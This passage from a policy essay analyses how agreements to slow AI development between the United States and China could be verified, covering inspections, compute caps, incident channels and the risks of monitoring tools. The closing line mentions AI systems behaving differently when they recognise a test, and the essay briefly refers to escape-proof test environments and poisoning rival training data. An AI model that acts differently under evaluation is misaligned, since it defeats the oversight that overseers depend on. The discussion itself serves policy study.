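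Even a small exemption for military sites, the obvious compromise, could be dangerous. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training, a secret site with 10,000 of them would perform 10¹⁹ a second. It could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at that size.

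A stricter approach would treat a refusal to admit inspectors as grounds for punishment, as sometimes happens with nuclear enrichment plants. This works best when only one country is under suspicion. If the United States and China both kept inspectors out of their military sites, each would have the same excuse to punish the other.

In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The promise shows that the two governments can agree on something without any verification tools, but it does not require either of them to open a military site.

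### What happens if a country expels the inspectors?

A country can withdraw access whenever it likes. Choussat and Khoja reply that its rival could still slow it down by restricting exports, sabotaging chip suppliers or attacking its training runs. For example, hackers could corrupt the training data.

Export controls would mostly affect future chips, so a country that already has large data centres could start a forbidden project the day after the inspectors left. Sabotage would be faster but might start a wider conflict. Choussat and Khoja themselves list a spiral of retaliatory sabotage among the dangers that a slowdown should prevent.

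Scher and colleagues also worry about how quickly a country could break out of an agreement. If governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They let the chips remain so that people can keep using today's AI, and accept the risk of a faster breakout.

The risk that a government will withdraw from an agreement is a poor reason to wait for better monitoring, since that government could also disconnect a network tap. Only hardware that blocks forbidden work would make much difference, and it would take longer to develop and install.

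### Moving computing away from research

Some limits can be checked with less access than a full inspection requires. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies keep their chips running but devote fewer of them to making AI more capable.

Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, when, and on which model and data. It would then sort the jobs into categories, using AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check the totals. Even before any limit existed, a company could use these disclosures to prove to its competitors that it was slowing down.

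In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially uses 64 percent of its computing for capabilities research and 19 percent for serving customers. After the change, capabilities research gets 19 percent and serving customers gets 51 percent. Safety research and filters against misuse also get more.

They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the start of rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan, which they published only six weeks before the cap would start.

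A rough calculation, separate from their model, shows why such a cap might gain a year. Cutting research from 64 to 15 percent of a company's computing reduces the computing available for research by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total computing doubles every six months, research has as much computing as before after 12.6 months.

| Research share before a 15% cap | Total computing doubles every | Time to regain the original research computing |
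|---|---|---|
| 64% | 6 months | 12.6 months |
| 64% | 12 months | 25 months |
| 40% | 6 months | 8.5 months |

The cap limits a share of a growing total, so it gains a fixed amount of time and then needs tightening. The real delay could be shorter if companies learned to do more with less computing, or if AI systems improved the research without needing many experiments.

Auditors could begin with ordinary company records, but one difficulty is that a company could hide work on chips it reports as idle. In the example, 7 percent of the chips are idle because they are spares, broken or newly delivered. At a company with 100,000 chips, auditors would have to confirm that 7,000 were idle.

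The other difficulty is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean admit that there are many borderline cases, and would count any work that improves capabilities even if it also makes AI safer. To get around this, the AI Futures Project, where they both work, suggested in August that companies use at least 70 percent of their computing to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. A company that used its safety research to improve capabilities would then be giving its discoveries to competitors.

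The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. A reader objected on its blog that no existing law mentions limits on training or on how companies divide their computing, so Congress would probably have to act first. Leicht and Singer note that voluntary coordination has legal problems too, because the president might be able to use competition law against it.

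### A halt to large training runs

Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter agreement, led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, an unmonitored owner could use them to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need almost two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

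Governments would bring existing chips under control by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, informants and surprise inspections. Inspectors would then stay at the monitored sites to check whether the chips were training models or only running them. Scher and colleagues think this would be enough if governments began now, but see no political will for it yet.

Their draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. They expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and spies. This ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because a research idea leaves far less evidence than a data centre.

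The four plans ask inspectors to check quite different things.

| Plan | What people could check now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection | Research, training and staff at known companies | Military sites and false records |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether a willing company keeps its own promises | Other companies and foreign governments |
| Compute reallocation | How a company divides its declared computing | Mislabelled work and hidden chips |
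| Halt to large training runs | Chip numbers and large training runs at known sites | Untraced chips and secret research |

Embedded evaluators are the only measure already in use. They require the least of a company and do not limit how fast it advances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to add speed limits but considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

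### Agreement first, better tools later

Supporters of these plans mostly want a crude agreement first and better checks later. Choussat and Khoja think inspections could support a slowdown for many years, long enough to develop more sophisticated methods. Larsen and Dean would use their year to prepare a more durable agreement, perhaps the halt that MIRI proposes. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors and gradually shift some of the checking to tamper-resistant chip features.

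This reverses the usual argument for building tools early. The agreement would delay the dangerous capability, and the delay would give engineers time to finish the tools. It works if

capability date without the agreement + delay gained ≥ date when the tools are installed.

Suppose the capability would arrive in month 12 without an agreement, and better verification tools need 24 months of research and six of installation. The agreement would then have to delay the capability by 18 months for the tools to be ready in time. A delay of 12 months, like the one Larsen and Dean estimate, would leave six months in which the capability existed but the tools were not yet in place. With the same delay but 16 months of research instead of 24, the tools would be in place by month 22, two months before the capability arrived.

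So tool research still matters after a crude agreement begins. In this example, finishing the tools a month earlier means the agreement has to depend on inspectors and auditors for one month less.

The crude agreement also has to remain effective for that long. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, a dangerous model that needs *R* times as much computing as a treaty permits will come within the limit after

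ln *R* / ln 3 years.

A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today is 100 times over a limit of 10²⁴, but at the ordinary pace of algorithmic progress, developers could train it legally after 4.2 years. A single breakthrough could shorten that time considerably. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 7, or almost two years of ordinary progress. If AI made algorithms improve tenfold each year, developers could train the model legally after only two years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training.

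Even if nobody cheats, the burden of monitoring might also lead either side to abandon a crude agreement before its limits become useless. In Gan's model of a pause, doubling the cost of monitoring makes the pause not worth starting. Large teams of foreign inspectors could be expensive, and the loss of secrets would add to the burden.

Starting too late would make an agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training. Inspectors would need to watch far more computers, and a copy of the model might already be on one they didn't know about.

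Governments may also lose interest once they have signed. The 1963 test ban ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and governments took another 33 years to sign a comprehensive ban. Negotiators could reduce this risk by giving a crude agreement an expiry date and requiring both sides to pay for work on its replacement.

On the other hand, a crude agreement could speed up the engineers' work. They could test devices in real data centres in both countries, where inspectors could tell them which alarms were false. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, so it seems reasonable to start with a crude agreement and develop better tools under it, provided the early failures are small enough to survive.

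### What early tools would still add

Better tools would make inspections less intrusive. Under whole-lab inspection, a foreign official might read thousands of private messages to confirm that a company had not run a forbidden experiment. A sealed system could check the relevant records and report only whether the company had complied. If a device could have answered METR's questions, METR would have had less need to see the material Anthropic later removed. However, no device yet proposed could judge how much AI speeds up research.

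Tools would also allow narrower limits. The simplest option from the AI Futures Project is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing to serve customers. This is easy to check, but it also stops safety experiments. The project expects preparation to make later limits more effective and less burdensome. Scher and colleagues expect finer controls in chips to permit more harmless uses with fewer inspections.

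Smaller organisations could save money as well. Under the 16-chip rule, a university with 40 H100s would have to move most of them to a monitored site. A cheap device that inspectors trusted might let it keep them where they are.

The tools could make the biggest difference at military sites, which neither government is likely to open to the other's inspectors. Both might accept a device that revealed only how much training had taken place there, and could then reach an agreement that would not be possible with inspectors alone.

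## Would governments use the tools if they had them?

A device that could check a military site without exposing its secrets would be useful only if the US and Chinese governments wanted to limit what happens there. Neither has publicly offered the other a verifiable limit on AI development. Verification tools could help if the reason is distrust, but they might not if the governments don't want limits.

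### The disagreement at Berkeley

About 40 people interested in AI verification discussed this question at a two-day workshop in Berkeley, California, in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, initiated the meeting. Participants disagreed about how much a tested, ready-to-install system would change political leaders' decisions.

The argument that verification tools would have a large effect is that many supporters of rapid AI development admit it is reckless but say that rivals would not stop. Reliable verification would address that concern by showing whether rivals had stopped. The argument against is that governments seem to have weighed the risks and rewards and chosen to accelerate, and being able to check on a rival would not be enough to change their minds.

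Participants did agree that people call the race inevitable partly because no robust verification exists. Even on the sceptical view, the research could prove decisive later if leaders came to believe that AI was extremely dangerous and that they had little time to act. The doubts deserve some weight because most people at the workshop had reason to hope their own work would matter.

Politicians' statements support both views. In May 2025 a New York Times interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Verification could address that fear. But in September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation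 and competition* (2026). A government that wants to extend its lead may reject a mutual limit even if it can verify compliance perfectly.

### How will and tools affect each other

An agreement needs both political will and an acceptable way to check compliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that both governments will want a limit in the next few years and, if they do, a 20 percent chance that they can agree on how to check it. The chance of an agreement is then 2 percent. If finished tools raised the 20 percent to 80 percent, the chance of an agreement would rise to 8 percent.

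If there were a 50 percent chance that both governments wanted a limit, instead of 10 percent, the same tools would raise the chance of an agreement from 10 to 40 percent. The tools are therefore much more useful when governments are more likely to want a limit, but they still have some value when governments probably don't.

Tools might also make governments more willing to agree to a limit. An official who thinks a limit would be impossible to check has little reason to risk a career by proposing it, and a working demonstration could change that. If finished tools also raised from 10 to 15 percent the chance that both governments want a limit, the chance of an agreement would be 12 percent instead of 8.

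Political will can also create verification tools, because governments pay for what they expect to need. Project Vela grew out of the test-ban talks, and the INF Treaty's inspections followed a change in Soviet policy. The best example of tools creating will is the satellites used to verify SALT I, although neither country had built them for a treaty.

### Telling distrust from lack of will

Governments would behave differently depending on which obstacle mattered more.

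| What to watch | If distrust is the main obstacle | If governments do not want limits |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional offers | Each side says which checks would persuade it to accept a limit | Neither side names any |
| Money | Governments pay to develop the missing tools | They leave the work to charities and start-ups |
| Existing methods | Governments accept limits they can already check | They turn those down too |
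| A successful demonstration | Objections to a limit weaken | Opponents find new objections |

Some of this evidence is ambiguous. A government might pay for monitoring tools because it wants to spy, or refuse inspectors because it wants to protect secrets. The fairest test would be whether governments accept a modest rule that is easy to check from outside, such as giving notice of every new data centre above a certain size. They would have little reason to reject such a rule out of distrust, because satellites could reveal most violations.

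The best evidence of whether governments would use verification tools would be conditional offers to limit AI if compliance could be verified. In the test-ban talks, the two sides bargained over how many inspections to allow, so both had accepted that some number might be enough. Washington and Beijing have not publicly bargained over AI in this way. The small amount of money going into verification also suggests a lack of will. Nobody can yet say how governments would respond to a successful demonstration, because no tool designed for use between rivals has passed adversarial tests.

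Another obstacle may be that governments disagree about the risks. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at a Brookings Institution event in October that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. Verification tools would do little to settle a disagreement over how dangerous AI is, though better evidence of the danger might do more.

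### What Washington has said

The Trump administration supports talks but opposes international control. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in September that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. In November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

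These objections do not rule out every agreement. Two countries could check on each other without creating a global regulator, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under SALT I. But a treaty body with its own inspectors would be much harder for this administration to accept.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, wants the United States to stay ahead in AI while they continue. After the Shenzhen summit, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

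There is a reasonable case for extending the lead first. A country two years ahead has more room to slow down for safety, and more to offer in a negotiation, than a country two months ahead. But the lead may be shrinking. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year. Such scores can miss real differences, especially when companies keep their best models private. If the lead is shrinking, though, a verified freeze would protect it better than a race would. That might appeal to people in Washington who care mainly about staying ahead, but it would give Beijing a reason to refuse.

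American AI companies have been more open to verification than their government. At a high-level UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Dario Amodei called for systems that would let states assess the most advanced models and verify each other's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

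### What Beijing has said

Chinese leaders speak more favorably of restraint. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that disorderly competition would turn AI into a "gray rhino", a danger everyone sees but nobody deals with. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But Xi did not offer to limit Chinese AI or to admit inspectors.

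China also has reasons to distrust an American proposal. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected further American restrictions. The new chip controls in November are unlikely to have changed their minds.

Chinese regulators have objected to the idea of monitoring built into American chips. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors" in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any, but Beijing still seems unlikely to accept a verification system that depends on secret features of American hardware. It would be more likely to accept separate devices that Chinese engineers can take apart.

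China may have too few such engineers. The Berkeley participants thought mainland China had a small but growing AI safety community and essentially no researchers working on treaty verification. Most Chinese AI companies do not publicly express serious concern about AI risks, and the participants could not tell whether the companies disagreed with Western worries or were keeping quiet about their own.

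There are exceptions. In Venice in 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, one of China's best-known computer scientists, joined Western scientists in calling for international funds for research on AI safety and verification. Chinese researchers also contributed to the 2026 paper by Shih, Song and colleagues on US–China verification.

The shortage could delay everything else, since China's defence ministry will not rely on a device just because American engineers have tested it. If Chinese specialists need two years to learn the field and run their own attacks, a tool the West finishes in 2028 might not be usable until 2030. Joint work would shorten the wait, but each government would have to let its experts share security knowledge with a rival.

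### The talks of September and November 2026

Xi and Trump agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are a few sentences long and nearly identical. Besides the incident channel, both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and another round of talks by November. Neither quoted text mentions verification.

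The U.S. and Chinese governments do not even use the same name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both governments had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese announcement calls it AI.

The incident channel is meant to let either side warn the other quickly about a serious problem with one of its models. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly what counted as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in which Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

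Bessent expected the November talks to cover ways to test advanced models before release and keep people in charge of them. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, gave a different list in an article that Wallstreetcn republished as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article proposed common standards for grading risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries.

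Yuyuan Tantian's proposal for incident reports comes closest to verification. The two sides would agree on deadlines, what information to share and what to do if one of them fails to report. But a country can object to a missing report only if it learns of the incident another way, so negotiators who took the proposal seriously would soon have to discuss how to check for unreported incidents.

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent called their agreement that people should always be involved in major military decisions one of the trip's main achievements. Neither his reported remarks nor Xinhua's account mentions verification. The promise would also be very hard to verify, since a strike an officer has approved looks the same from outside as one a computer launched alone.

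It is unclear whether a separate session of the AI dialogue took place. Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as planned for November. Abiri wanted that round to discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Verification was therefore not on the public agenda in either month, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. But the dialogue could still help prepare for verification. At the Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, recommended technical exchanges on subjects such as how to build a secure test environment that an AI model cannot escape. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting by sharing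 limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Such exchanges would not require either side to accept a limit on AI development, and they could introduce the engineers who might one day have to inspect each other's equipment.

### Surveillance

Tools that arrive before an agreement could also do harm, because governments could use them for other purposes.

Cankaya's design requires the company to keep the original data behind the hashes. A company that answers 17 billion requests a day would store 510 billion records in 30 days, many of them private conversations. Hashes would hide the records from the foreign government, but the company's own government could still demand them.

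Quick deletion would help. If the verifier chose its 3,000 samples within a day, the company could destroy nearly all the other records. But if evidence of cheating emerged a month later, investigators would have no earlier records to examine.

A government could also change the software that searches conversations for forbidden AI research so that it searches for political dissent. Within the treaty system, the sealed clusters' results must all match, so one government could not easily make this change in secret. But nothing would prevent a government from building a similar system at home without the foreign partner.

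Verification might sometimes protect people from their own governments. The Berkeley workshop's organisers hoped it could help guard against the use of AI to identify protesters. But a government would have to let outsiders check how it uses AI, and the governments most likely to abuse AI are the least likely to agree to that.

### Control over computing

A chip that can block forbidden training gives power to whoever decides what it blocks. A government with that power could cripple a rival's data centres during a crisis or favour companies it liked. At the Security Council meeting, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, named concentration of power as one of three major threats from AI. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, warned at the same meeting of an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

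The simplest safeguard is to build tools that observe but cannot interfere. A network tap or power sensor can detect a violation but cannot turn off a chip. This largely removes the danger of a remote switch, but makes enforcement slower.

If the United States and China did want chips that block forbidden work, they could require both governments to approve any change to what the chips allow. Neither could then use the chips against the other, but they could still use them together against a third country, which would have no vote. Requiring more governments to approve changes would make both this and responding to a real violation harder.

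High thresholds would exempt universities and small companies, since monitoring would apply only to large groups of chips. As algorithms improve, however, the parties may have to lower the thresholds to keep catching equally dangerous models. Delangue proposes wider use of open-source AI to counter concentration, but that would make dangerous models harder to control, because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it.

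### Leaked secrets

Monitoring equipment gives spies something new to attack. The Berkeley participants were particularly concerned about moving confidential data into the auditing computers and about physical access to sensitive parts. They also found a possible conflict with Security Level 5, the strictest level on RAND's scale for protecting AI models. Its network encryption requirements may make it harder to link tapped traffic to declared work. The participants discussed ways around this.

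Most proposals deal with leaks by limiting what can leave the auditing system. With a similar aim, the *AViD Workshop 2026* examined how outsiders could produce trustworthy evidence about AI without unrestricted access to models or data centres.

How well this works depends on the size of the secret. Suppose a dishonest verifier finds a way to smuggle out 1,000 bits of information a day.

| Secret | Approximate size | Time to leak it |
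|---|---|---|
| A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each | 16 trillion bits | 44 million years |
| A 5,000-character description of a training method | 40,000 bits | 40 days |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 6 hours |

Output limits would therefore protect the model extremely well, but they would have to be much tighter to protect keys and ideas. Keeping keys out of the auditing system and changing them often would deal with most of the risk to keys. There is no similar remedy for training methods, because a company cannot routinely replace a method that works.

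Building the tools early should reduce this danger, provided that engineers use the extra time to test them by attacking them. A leak does little harm at a test site that contains no real secrets, but in a device that governments installed in a hurry, it could give away a company's most valuable research.

### False confidence

A weak tool may be worse than none if governments overestimate it. Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that a rival is cheating, and an audit finds nothing. If they believe the tool catches 95 percent of cheaters, they will lower their estimate to about 1 percent. If it actually catches only 50 percent, the chance is 11 percent, nine times what they believe. They might cut back on intelligence work or delay their own defences because of an error in the tool's specifications.

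The contest proposed by the Institute for Progress would help by measuring the detection rate. That measurement would become outdated as cheaters learned new methods, so the contests would have to continue after an agreement began. The true detection rate is also probably lower than the measured one, because contestants playing for prize money may be less capable than a hostile intelligence agency.

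Contests also would not show whether the safety tests an agreement required were any good. Sheehan noted that some AI systems may behave differently when they recognise a test.
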